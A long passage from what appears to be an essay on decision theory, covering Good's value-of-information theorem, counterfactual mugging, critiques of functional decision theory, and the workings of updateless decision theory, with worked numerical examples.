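Good assumed that the agent would conditionalize and asked whether it should look at the evidence. One can also assume that the agent will receive the evidence and ask how it should respond. Pettigrew calls the resulting case for conditionalization the expected pragmatic utility argument and credits it to Savage, Good and Brown (1976). In a given decision problem, each updating rule leads to a policy, because the agent's new credences determine which action it will take. Judged by the agent's prior, conditionalization leads to the best policy, so it does at least as well as any other rule in every decision problem and strictly better in some.

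Suppose the doctor's credence falls to 0.3 after a negative result, instead of the 0.2 that conditionalization requires. This error is harmless in the treatment problem, because leaving the patient untreated is better at any credence below 3/7, or about 0.43. But the doctor would also pay 0.25 for a contract that pays 1 if the patient is infected, and under the prior that contract is worth only 0.20 after a negative result. Since a negative result has probability 0.5, the expected loss under the prior is 0.025. For any wrong credence, there is some price at which the mistake matters.

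Greaves and Wallace (2006) gave a version of the argument that concerns accuracy rather than actions. One measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the patient is infected and 0 if not. After a negative result, a credence of x has an expected squared error of 0.16 + (x − 0.2)², which is lowest when x is 0.2. Under the prior, conditionalization has a strictly lower expected error than any rule that departs from it after an observation of positive probability. Their result holds for any "strictly proper" measure, meaning one where the expected inaccuracy calculated from any credence is lowest for that credence alone. The argument works for the same reason as the policy argument, because expected accuracy is also a sum with a separate term for each observation.

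In their standard form, both arguments compare only rules that fix a single response to each piece of evidence. Pettigrew also considers rules that allow more than one. He imagines a forecaster who gives probability 0.60 to a hurricane having hit Panama City, 0.20 to Pensacola, and the remaining 0.20 to two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, conditionalization raises her credence in Panama City to 0.75. Suppose her rule instead allows either 0.70 or 0.80. If the rule works similarly when she learns that the hurricane hit outside Florida, no Dutch book is possible against her, because her prior is a weighted average of the credences the rule allows.

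The expected-utility argument can still count against such a rule. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.70 and 0.80, and someone offers her a contract at 0.72 that pays 1 if the hurricane hit Panama City. If she conditionalized, she would always buy it, for an expected gain of 0.03. With the coin she buys it only half the time, so her expected gain is only 0.015. Pettigrew describes a way to escape this criticism too. If she treats ending up at 0.80 as further evidence, some extension of her prior will make her rule a case of conditionalization. But this is a poor defence if she knows that her credence depended only on a coin toss.

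Under the pragmatic argument, the best rule is the one with the highest ex ante value. Anyone who conditionalizes for this reason accepts the prior as the right standard for judging how to respond to evidence. By that standard, refusing to pay Omega is a mistake, so anyone who defends refusing needs another reason to act on updated beliefs.

### The step that fails under policy dependence

In counterfactual mugging, let x be 1 if the agent's policy is to pay after tails and 0 if its policy is to refuse. The ex ante value of the policy is

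V = ½ × 10,000x + ½ × (−100x).

The first term is for heads and the second is for tails, but both contain x, the action planned for tails. An agent that has seen tails and updated on it considers only the second term, which is largest when x is 0. The whole sum is 4,950x, which is largest when x is 1. The agent's probabilities are correct, and heads and tails form a partition. The proof fails only where it assumes that changing the plan for one observation does not affect the terms for the others.

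Counting Omega's prediction as part of the state does not repair the proof. The payoff would then depend only on the state and the action, but the probability of the state "heads, and Omega predicted payment" would depend on the policy, whereas the proof uses the same P(s and e) for every policy.

None of this gives the agent a reason to doubt that the coin landed tails. The accuracy of its credence after tails does not depend on the credence it would have had after heads, so Greaves and Wallace's argument for conditionalizing still applies. But it does not follow that the agent should choose each action by its updated credences, even though those credences are right.

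An updating agent in this position can have a reason to avoid free information. Suppose Omega keeps the coin covered and lets the agent choose whether to look before answering. If it doesn't look, it has to give one answer for both results, and it agrees to pay because agreeing is worth $4,950 on average. If it looks, it will refuse after tails, and Omega will foresee this and pay nothing after heads. An updating agent that understands the situation would therefore pay up to $4,950 to keep the coin covered. An agent that chooses a whole policy would pay nothing to keep it covered, because it would give the same answer whether it looked or not.

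### Other ways in which free information can be unwelcome

Policy dependence is only one way the theorem's conclusion can fail. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists several others and credits the people who identified them. An agent will pay to avoid free information if it foresees that learning will lead to choices, its own or someone else's, that are worse by its present beliefs. Each condition below can fail in a way that has this result, though sometimes only for agents with a particular decision theory.

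*Other people must not react to what the agent learns.* Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that their reactions can reduce welfare. Suppose two merchants each have a ship at sea and know that exactly one ship will sink, with equal chances for each. A ship that arrives brings in 100. Both merchants are risk-averse and value a sum of money at its square root. If they agree to split the proceeds equally, each is sure of 50, valued at about 7.07. If both hear which ship sank before they sign, the lucky owner will refuse to share. Before the news arrives, each merchant then faces an even chance of 100 or nothing, which has an average value of 5, the same as a certain 25. Each would therefore pay up to 25 to delay the news until they had signed. But a merchant who could get the news in secret would benefit from it, signing only if their own ship had sunk.

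Alice, in the card game, also has a reason not to look at her card. If Bob sees that she hasn't looked, he will infer nothing from her not showing it. An Alice who updates would pay up to 25 cents to be seen not looking, because if she looked, she would show low cards, and doing so would cost her 25 cents more on average. Unlike the merchants, she could also avoid this loss by following a policy of never showing her card.

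*The agent's acts must not bear on the state.* Skyrms imagines that the experimenter in Newcomb's problem offers the agent a peek into the opaque box and says the predictions are just as reliable for people who get this offer. An agent that follows EDT knows that it will take both boxes once it sees the contents, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the agent would pay up to $979,000 not to peek, the difference between the values it assigns to taking one box and taking both. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes either way and has no reason to refuse the peek. Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for CDT, provided the observation is free and only gives information about the state.

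The observation itself must not change the state either. Skyrms recalls a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. When asked at the crucial moment whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to check. It would have been sensible to pay to prevent that test because it used up the match, not because the information was harmful.

*Probabilities must add up over infinite lists.* The standard theory assumes countable additivity, which means that if the events in an infinite list are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti required this only for finite lists, which allows a "fair lottery" over the whole numbers, where each number has a probability of zero. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that Good's theorem can fail for probabilities that add up only over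 finite lists.

Suppose that an agent and a rival each draw a number from such a lottery, and the agent owns a contract that pays 1 if its own number is larger. By symmetry, the contract is worth 0.50. But whatever number the agent sees, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger. The agent therefore becomes certain that the rival's number is larger and will sell the contract for 0.40, a price it would reject before looking. So it should be willing to pay up to 0.10 not to look. In the proof, adding up the columns would be a mistake, because each possible number has probability zero and contributes nothing to the total.

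*Credences must be precise.* Some philosophers represent an agent's deep uncertainty by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem does not carry over to these agents under the plausible decision theories now available. The result depends largely on how the agent handles a sequence of decisions. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, connect the problem to dilation, in which new information makes a credence less precise.

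For example, suppose an agent has a credence of exactly 0.5 that a fair coin landed heads, and no idea whether an unrelated claim Y is true, so that its credence in Y covers the whole range from 0 to 1. An informant offers to reveal whether "heads" and Y have the same truth value. Whatever the answer, the agent's credence in heads will spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Before hearing it, the agent would pay 0.40 for a contract that pays 1 on heads, for an expected gain of 0.10. Afterwards, an agent that judges each option by the worst probability in its set would refuse the contract, so it would pay up to 0.10 not to hear the answer.

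*The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition.* Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. By glancing at it, the agent learns the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so its credence that the position is even rises to two thirds, although the position is odd. Wherever the hand is, looking makes the agent favor the wrong answer in this way. Suppose a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and returns a dollar if it wins. The agent will decline both bets before looking, but after looking it will always buy the one that loses, so it would pay up to 60 cents not to look. A computer that could read the clock exactly and was programmed to place the winning bet would make 40 cents every time. Conditionality still holds here, but looking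 is a bad way to take advantage of it.

One objection is that an agent can always tell what its evidence is. If it knew that it had learned "52, 53 or 54" and nothing more, it could work out that the hand was at 53, and the possible pieces of evidence would form a partition again. Ahmed and Salow answer that nobody could learn anything so exact from a glance. Another objection is that the agent would be most confident in the middle position. They accept that this can remove the problem, but with suitably priced bets the problem remains as long as each neighbouring position gets a credence above 0.25. The example depends on contested assumptions about perception. The assumption of a partition is easier to defend for an artificial agent with a digital record of its inputs, but only if the agent can consult the record and knows how its inputs came about. The overlapping clues in Gallow's experiment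 with the hidden object raise the same difficulty without blurred vision.

*The agent must maximize expected utility.* Many people break this condition in the Allais paradox, where the prizes depend on a ticket from 1 to 100:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
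| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B but D to C. Suppose they can find out, before choosing, whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, the two gambles in each pair pay the same. If it isn't, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B after learning this must also prefer C to D. In at least one of the two problems, they will then be willing to take the gamble they currently reject. Ahmed and Salow point out that a bookmaker could charge such a person a dollar for the right to choose D without finding out. They don't claim that Allais preferences are rational, but they think the question is open enough that "look before you leap" is not a platitude.

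*The agent must expect to respond well to what it learns.* Good's proof assumes the agent is certain that it will conditionalize and then pick the best action. Suppose the doctor expects to hand the patient over to a colleague who reads test results backwards and so treats only after a negative result. That policy is worth 52 and treating at once is worth 65, so the doctor would give up as much as 13 to have the decision made before the test. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are not dangerous. Ulysses does not regard this change of mind as learning, because his present credence that the rocks are dangerous stays high even conditional on his later thinking them safe. He therefore tries to avoid hearing the song, and makes sure that he cannot act on his new beliefs if he does hear it. An updating agent that knows it will face Omega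 may have reason to take similar precautions, even though it expects its later beliefs to be entirely correct.

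## The case for acting on what you now know

Both sides accept that a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 before the toss. Those who would still refuse to pay think a rational agent picks the best option in its actual situation, given everything it knows. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* describes practical rationality as "making the best of the hands you were dealt". Once the coin has landed tails, the agent's best option is to keep its $100.

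Most academic decision theorists would presumably agree, since CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. Paying has more support on internet forums, where many people favour *functional decision theory* (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure, including wherever someone else runs that procedure to predict what the agent will do. A forum post from June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, guesses that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. FDT's critics and the earlier defenders of CDT write mostly about blackmail and Newcomb's problem, but four of their arguments also apply to counterfactual mugging.

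### Paying buys nothing

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. FDT says to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who they can tell won't pay. Schwarz replies that this victim has already received the threat: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Similarly, an agent that has seen tails can no longer get the $10,000.

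In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill turns this thought into a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each action would bring should take the action with the highest payoff. After tails, the agent is certain to lose $100 if it pays and nothing if it doesn't, so the principle forbids paying.

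None of this contradicts the policy calculation, whose $4,950 includes half of a prize the agent now knows it won't receive. The two sides disagree about whether that prize should still count. Guaranteed Payoffs expresses the refuser's view that it should not, but provides no separate reason for that view. The principle also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker, once safely in the city, should keep the fare.

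In a comment on MacAskill's note, Demski replied that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents get into it. Omega's request makes sense only as one of two possible results of a coin toss, so Demski would score agents on both results. Someone who refuses the request can accept this way of testing agents and still deny that an agent should rate its options that way during the test.

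Another reply questions whether the agent knows that it is in the tails world. A reader of Schwarz's post passed on an argument from the LessWrong user dxu that the blackmail victim may exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning about what would happen. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts something similar for nearly perfect predictors, which Neal thinks could work only by simulating people's thoughts. Participants could not then tell whether they were the real person or the simulation, and Neal argues that in that case even CDT recommends taking one box. But Neal also describes predictors that rely on ordinary statistical patterns and are just accurate enough for EDT to favour one box, and argues that people facing them should take both. Omega has to be right only 50.5% of the time for paying to be the better policy, and it might manage that without simulating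 anyone. If so, the agent knows that the prize is gone, and this reply fails.

### A good disposition can lead to an irrational act

MacAskill distinguishes what makes an act right from how an agent should choose its acts. In chess, checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will lose to one who follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. Its defenders can hold that the right sort of person to be is one who pays, and that the right act after tails is to refuse. Parfit said the same about the hitchhiker. On this view, the policy calculation is correct, but the $4,950 is the value of a disposition to pay.

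One way to resist is to judge acts by the procedure that produces them. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments of this kind, which hold that if a way of deliberating benefits the agent overall, it is rational to act on it even when it calls for something the agent currently prefers not to do. The usual worry is that this means following a rule even when one can see that it does harm. A payer can answer that an agent willing to make an exception after tails never had the valuable disposition. That is true, so no agent can both have the disposition and refuse to pay. But MacAskill never claimed that an agent could do both, so the answer doesn't settle whether paying is rational.

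Schwarz suggests getting the benefits of a good disposition by changing what the agent wants. Under CDT, a proud person who would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and a traveller who hates to break promises will pay the driver. Schwarz says he would design a successful agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care what happens to others. This works less well for counterfactual mugging, because the agent would have to care, after tails, about money it would have received after heads, and few people have such a desire.

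### Why defer to a less informed self?

An agent that has seen the coin land knows everything it knew before the toss, plus the result, so it seems perverse to let its earlier view decide what it does. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and preferred hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean ordering avocado, but Demski replied that the policy with the highest value under the prior is to order whichever sandwich turns out to taste better.

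Demski is right, and the point weakens the argument considerably. An agent picks the same sandwich whether it acts on updated beliefs or follows the best policy, and the two methods agree in every problem without policy dependence. So the fact that informed choices are generally better is no evidence about which method is better in the unusual problems where they disagree.

A refuser who updates because doing so leads to the best policy has already accepted that policies should be judged by the prior. A safer justification is that updating makes beliefs more accurate and that an agent should act on its most accurate beliefs. This position is consistent, but the payer accepts the first claim and rejects the second. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a forum post from July 2026, describes paying as something like cooperating with one's past self, and treats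 this as a consideration outside decision theory. A refuser could agree, and pay if they cared about what their past self wanted.

### Rewards for a certain kind of agent

Critics have long taunted people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, saying they can't be very clever if they end up poor. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that they never had a chance at the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had made the same point in 1978, arguing that someone who is good at predicting behaviour and rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. A refuser can likewise say that Omega has set up a prize for agents who would make a bad choice, and that missing the prize doesn't show that the refuser made a mistake.

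In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz shows how easily a similar problem could reward agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In his example, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's version, so those who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz considers the two problems equally far-fetched.

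If the predictors are perfect and the agent will face either Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge, a disposition to take one box in the original problem is better only if the original has a probability above about 0.50025. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the problems are not equally common, since people often trust those they judge trustworthy, whereas demons that punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz wondered how far such everyday cases resemble Newcomb's problem, since real people also care about integrity and reputation. Either way, someone who chooses policies by the prior has already allowed for these probabilities. Newcomb's Revenge is evidence against the claim that one disposition is best everywhere, but it gives no reason to refuse if the agent thinks Omega is the more likely of the two.

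Lewis regretted that the argument about riches ended in "a standoff". Suppose a predictor promises a million to anyone who makes the choice that EDT counts as irrational. The promise makes that choice good news, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the supposition. A supporter of EDT can therefore consistently deny that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. This defence fails for EDT in counterfactual mugging, because EDT agents know the coin landed tails and refuse to pay. But someone who chooses policies by the prior can still use it. If the prior takes account of Omega's rule, the policy that Omega rewards is the best policy, and so a rational one by that person's standard. The defence covers only rewards for what an agent would do, so it doesn't apply to MacAskill's example of a world that burns followers of FDT at the stake, where they would do badly whatever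 policy they chose.

### What "doing better" measures

Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT by saying that its followers achieve more utility. MacAskill finds that their paper uses this claim in several senses, including winnings over a lifetime, average winnings when one dilemma repeats, and winnings in possible worlds other than the agent's own. These measures can favour different theories. He adds that the best procedure for lifetime winnings would look like none of the standard theories, since nobody has time to calculate expected utilities at every moment.

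Schwarz argues that comparing winnings is relevant only if the agents faced the same choice, and that each decision theory has a different definition of "the same choice". He would hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, such as the contents of the boxes. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, would compare agents that have the same information when they choose. Supporters of FDT group situations more broadly, so that an agent who sees a full transparent box and one who sees an empty box count as facing the same problem. The table shows who does better under each standard, including counterfactual mugging in the last column.

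| What the comparison holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything outside the agent's control | Taking both | Taking both | Refusing |
| The agent's information | Taking one | Taking both | Refusing |
| Only the rules of the problem | Taking one | Taking one | Paying |

Schwarz admits that he has no neutral reason for preferring the first row, and says nobody has one for the other rows either. He concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question.

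Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, thinks some of them work. In his example Bluecomb, an observer puts a million in the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both, those who take one box will be richer, although everyone would gain $1,000 by taking both. Wells says that Newcomb's problem is similar, with a feature of the brain in place of eye colour. The comparison is imperfect, because eye colour doesn't depend on how people make decisions, whereas a good predictor may be detecting how they decide. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* challenges the defence that people who take both boxes had no opportunity to get rich. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts freely, but a bystander would have stepped in if they had been about to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who thinks the bystander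 deprives this person of alternatives cannot also use that defence.

Wells then looks for a problem that gives everyone an equal opportunity. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is plainly foolish. But a predictor has already guessed whether the agent will pay, and has set a light that gives information about both the guess and the contents. If the light is on, the agent pays, and the predictor guessed correctly, the box must hold the cheque, so the agent gains $3,000 after paying. If the agent instead takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the bill, and the average gain is about $2,667. An EDT agent would therefore pay, and similar reasoning leads it to pay if the light is off. Since it foresees this, it will pay $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and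 then take the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

This is a more convincing test than Newcomb's problem, because a coin toss, not a prediction, determines what is in the box. But it doesn't favour updating over choosing a policy using the prior. The best policy is also to look at the light and take the box for free, so an agent that followed it would do as well as the CDT agent.

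Gallow proposes another standard in *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a character who takes one box and a character who takes both. The second character eventually argues that rationality shows in how much wealth an agent creates over the long run, not how much it ends up with. This standard fits the idea that taking both boxes adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left, but someone who takes one box has no obvious reason to accept the standard.

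### Imposing a decision theory on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the question more precise by asking which decision theory a policymaker should want people to follow. Suppose a government could make everyone follow decision theory *d*, for example through education. Sjölander measures the theory's performance by E(U(d)), the average utility people would then have. This differs from comparing people who already follow different theories, because those people may differ in other ways.

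In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small sum and z the large one. Sjölander assumes that people have correct beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects someone to take both boxes when the government imposes CDT instead of EDT. Imposing CDT gains x for each person and costs zΔ on average, so CDT performs better if

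Δ < x/z.

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. The predictor's accuracy in the existing population doesn't determine Δ. For example, MacAskill imagines a predictor that relies on Scots tending to take one box and the English tending to take both. Suppose half the population is Scottish, and 90% of each group follows that tendency. Suppose also that another predictor is equally accurate but detects which theory each person follows.

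| The predictor detects | One-boxers now | Two-boxers now | Everyone learns to take one | Everyone learns to take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | $900,000 | $101,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Decision theory | $900,000 | $101,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The existing winnings are identical, but the best lesson to teach depends on the predictor. In the first row Δ is 0, because teaching the Scots to take both boxes doesn't change their nationality. In the second row it is 0.8. The threshold is so low that teaching people to take one box would be better even if the predictor relied mainly on nationality and only slightly on what they had learned.

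In counterfactual mugging, teaching people to pay is better by Sjölander's measure if the lesson raises the probability that Omega expects payment by more than one percentage point, the margin found earlier. If the policymaker counts only people whose coin has landed tails, teaching them to refuse is better by $100 however well Omega detects the lesson. Sjölander's measure replaces a vague claim about who does better with one that researchers could test, but it doesn't determine which population they should average over. A refuser can also argue that the best theory to teach may not be the one that correctly identifies rational acts.

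### Plans to choose and plans to carry out

The policy calculation treats paying as part of a plan. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, calls a plan *choosable* if an agent choosing among whole plans could rationally choose it, and *implementable* if the agent could rationally take each step when the time came. He gives an example in which, under some forms of CDT, a plan is choosable but not implementable, although it seems natural to expect every choosable plan to be implementable.

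The agent first takes one or both of two boxes, or lets a fair coin decide. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take one box. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice but not the result of a coin toss. The agent then bets on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes it took. A bet on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on a mismatch wins $75 or loses $25.

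Suppose the agent has to choose a whole plan. If it settles on taking one box and betting on a match, it can be sure that the predictor expected one box. It then sees that taking both boxes and betting on a mismatch would bring $175 instead of $125. The agent has a similar reason to abandon every other plan except tossing the coin and betting on a mismatch, which brings $75 on average. If the agent makes the two choices separately, it can take one box, become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and then bet on a match, which brings $125 in total.

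Schwarz concludes that a causal theorist need not want the two kinds of plan to agree here. The agent that controls both choices at once is worse off because the predictor is less likely to have left it $100. Its greater control is evidence that its options are worse, and the intuition that good plans should be implementable rests on the assumption that greater control is not such evidence. He also shows that choosable plans are implementable in all but some bizarre cases under a more permissive form of CDT, which allows any option that is best on the assumption that the agent chooses it.

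This defence doesn't extend to counterfactual mugging. Schwarz assumes that the agent learns nothing relevant between its choices, but in the mugging it learns how the coin landed before deciding whether to pay. The planner also has the advantage here. An agent that could choose a whole plan before Omega's prediction would gain $4,950 on average by planning to pay, and an agent that chooses step by step would miss that gain. An agent that refuses to pay has to explain why its choice differs from that plan by pointing to what it has since learned, which again raises the question of whether its earlier view has any authority over its present choice.

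Gallow raised a harder case in a comment on Schwarz's post. An agent picks one of boxes A, B and C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next, and a demand for $100 in the third. Whatever the agent's credence that it will keep its box, CDT values swapping at $40 more than keeping. So the agent pays $60 and ends up with an empty box that it could have picked for free. This policy is dominated, which is a worse fault than having a low ex ante value. Schwarz replied that the agent should remain undecided or choose at random, but he agreed that the case was worrying and suggested trouble once agents learn things between choices.

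### Paying to be unable to refuse

An updating agent that hears of Omega's deal before the toss would give up almost $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay after tails. A defender of updating can explain this without contradiction. Installing the device before Omega makes its prediction causes Omega to pay the prize after heads, while paying after tails causes nothing good. Schwarz adds that an agent bound by the device doesn't decide to pay. It carries out a plan like an automaton, so the defender doesn't have to call the same decision both rational and irrational.

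The explanation has a price, which shows up if the device costs $1,000:

| Course of action | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the device, then pay Omega | +$9,000 | −$1,100 |
| Pay Omega without the device | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse, with no device | $0 | $0 |

Buying the device is $1,000 worse than paying, whichever way the coin lands. The defender must therefore say that the middle row was never open to a rational agent, because the agent could foresee that it would refuse. On this view, the agent treats its own later choice as a fact to work around, as Ulysses did, even though, unlike Ulysses, it expects to reason well from true beliefs. A defender can accept that it is sometimes worth paying to avoid good reasoning, but can't also claim that the agent loses money only because of Omega, since an agent with the same information and opportunities could have saved the $1,000 by being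 willing to pay.

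## The updateless view: choose the policy by the prior

An *updateless agent* pays Omega even without a commitment device. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under its prior, then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it observes. It judges policies by the same prior before and after the coin lands, so it never has to guard against its own later choices.

The idea of choosing whole policies predates counterfactual mugging. The philosopher David Gauthier argued for it in 1994, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004. In an August 2009 post on the forum that hosts Nesov's problem, Wei Dai described a general procedure that became known as *updateless decision theory* (UDT). According to the forum's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, Dai was partly guessing at a theory that Yudkowsky had been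 slow to publish.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein found two separate ideas in Dai's proposal. The first is to choose a policy without first updating on any observation. The second is to ask what would happen if the agent's *algorithm* gave a different output. Functional decision theory (FDT) combines the two.

### How an updateless agent decides

The procedure has four steps:

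1. List the available policies.
2. Work out the expected utility of each under the prior, including its effects on anyone who predicts the agent.
3. Take the policy with the highest expected utility.
4. Look up the action it assigns to the observation actually made.

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, calculate the winnings from two policies when the predictor is right 99% of the time. The table adds the other two policies.

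| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | Take only the second box | $990,000 |
| Take only the second box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take only the second box | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind if the second box is full and take it if the second box is empty. An agent that follows this policy uses what it sees, but it compares policies by the probabilities it had before looking. An updating agent that sees a full box gives that case a probability of 1 and takes both boxes. The updateless agent still counts the 99% of cases in which a policy of taking both would have left it facing an empty box.

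McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the calculation formally. Let M(f, h) be the probability that the world would follow history h if the agent implemented policy f, and let U(h) be the utility of that history. The agent picks the policy that maximizes

EU(f) = Σₕ M(f, h) × U(h).

No observation appears in this formula. The agent can therefore do the calculation once, remember the winning policy, and never calculate another expected utility.

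### UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, waits for an observation and then compares the actions it could take in response, rather than whole policies. It still evaluates each action by the prior. After tails in counterfactual mugging, it calculates the average gain, over both results of the toss, if its algorithm were to answer "pay" to the input "tails". That gain is $4,950, so it pays.

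In 2010 Dai noticed a problem that this version can get wrong. Omega copies an agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy chooses A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 has to work out what its own choice implies about copy 2's. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and copy 1 gets nothing either way. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A, and copy 1 gets $10 either way. Copy 1 has no reason to prefer either letter, so it might as well pick A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither gets paid.

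UDT 1.1 solves this by choosing the whole mapping from observations to actions. The two middle rows of the table tie for first. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way, perhaps by taking the row that comes first alphabetically. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. If each copy tossed a coin instead, they would be paid only half the time.

Both copies running UDT 1.0 would choose correctly if copy 1 assumed that copy 2 would choose B and copy 2 assumed that copy 1 would choose A, but whoever supplied those beliefs would already have solved the coordination problem. UDT 1.1 has limits too, because its solution relies on the copies having the same code and preferences. Two agents with different code may break the tie in different ways.

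UDT 1.0 can also fail to coordinate with itself across possible worlds. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees a coin toss and asks for either $10 or $20. It gets the money only if it would have asked for the same amount had the coin landed the other way. Suppose it assigns probability r to asking for $10 in the other case, whatever it asks for now. Asking for $10 is then worth 10r and asking for $20 is worth 20(1 − r), so UDT 1.0 asks for $10 if r is above two thirds. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, each of which specifies a request for heads and a request for tails, and chooses to ask for $20 in both cases.

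### Betting at conditional odds

In problems without policy dependence, an agent that never changes its weights bets exactly as a conditionalizing agent would. Unlike the merchant who ignored bad news, it is not bound to keep betting at its original odds.

Suppose an updateless merchant has the same prior as before. Foul weather has probability 0.5, and the ship has a 0.30 chance of docking by Friday if the weather is foul. The policy "after foul weather, pay 0.50 for a contract that pays 1 if the ship docks" gains 0.50 with probability 0.15 and loses 0.50 with probability 0.35. It is worth −0.10 under the prior, so the merchant rejects it, even though the prior probability that the ship will dock is 0.50. In general, a policy of paying c after observing E for a contract on H is worth

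P(H and E) × (1 − c) − P(not-H and E) × c = P(E) × [P(H | E) − c].

This is positive only if c is below P(H | E). The same calculation for selling the contract gives a positive value only if c is above P(H | E). The agent therefore buys and sells at the old conditional credence, while still using the prior in its calculations.

Lewis's diachronic Dutch book works only against an agent whose later prices differ from its earlier conditional credences, so it doesn't work against this merchant. There is also a more direct proof that bets can't guarantee an updateless agent a loss. The agent accepts a bet, early or late, only if the bet's expected value under the prior is at least zero, so the expected values of all its bets add up to at least zero. Bets that together lost money in every case would have a negative total, so the agent can't have accepted all of them.

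The proof also covers Gallow's hidden-object case, where conditionalizing on overlapping clues led to a certain loss of 1/6. The agent has sold a contract on "green sphere" for 1/3 and considers a policy of buying it back for 1/2 whichever clue it hears. The contract is worth only 1/3 under the prior, so the agent declines. Buying it back after only one of the clues doesn't help either, no matter how the experimenter chooses which clue to give when both are true. Gallow's earlier reply still applies, since an agent that can make its actions depend on which clue it hears can already tell the clues apart.

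The same reasoning shows how an updateless agent learns. Suppose it has to predict the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white balls, and a proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to give red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red, and so on. These are the same probabilities a Bayesian would reach by updating on each draw.

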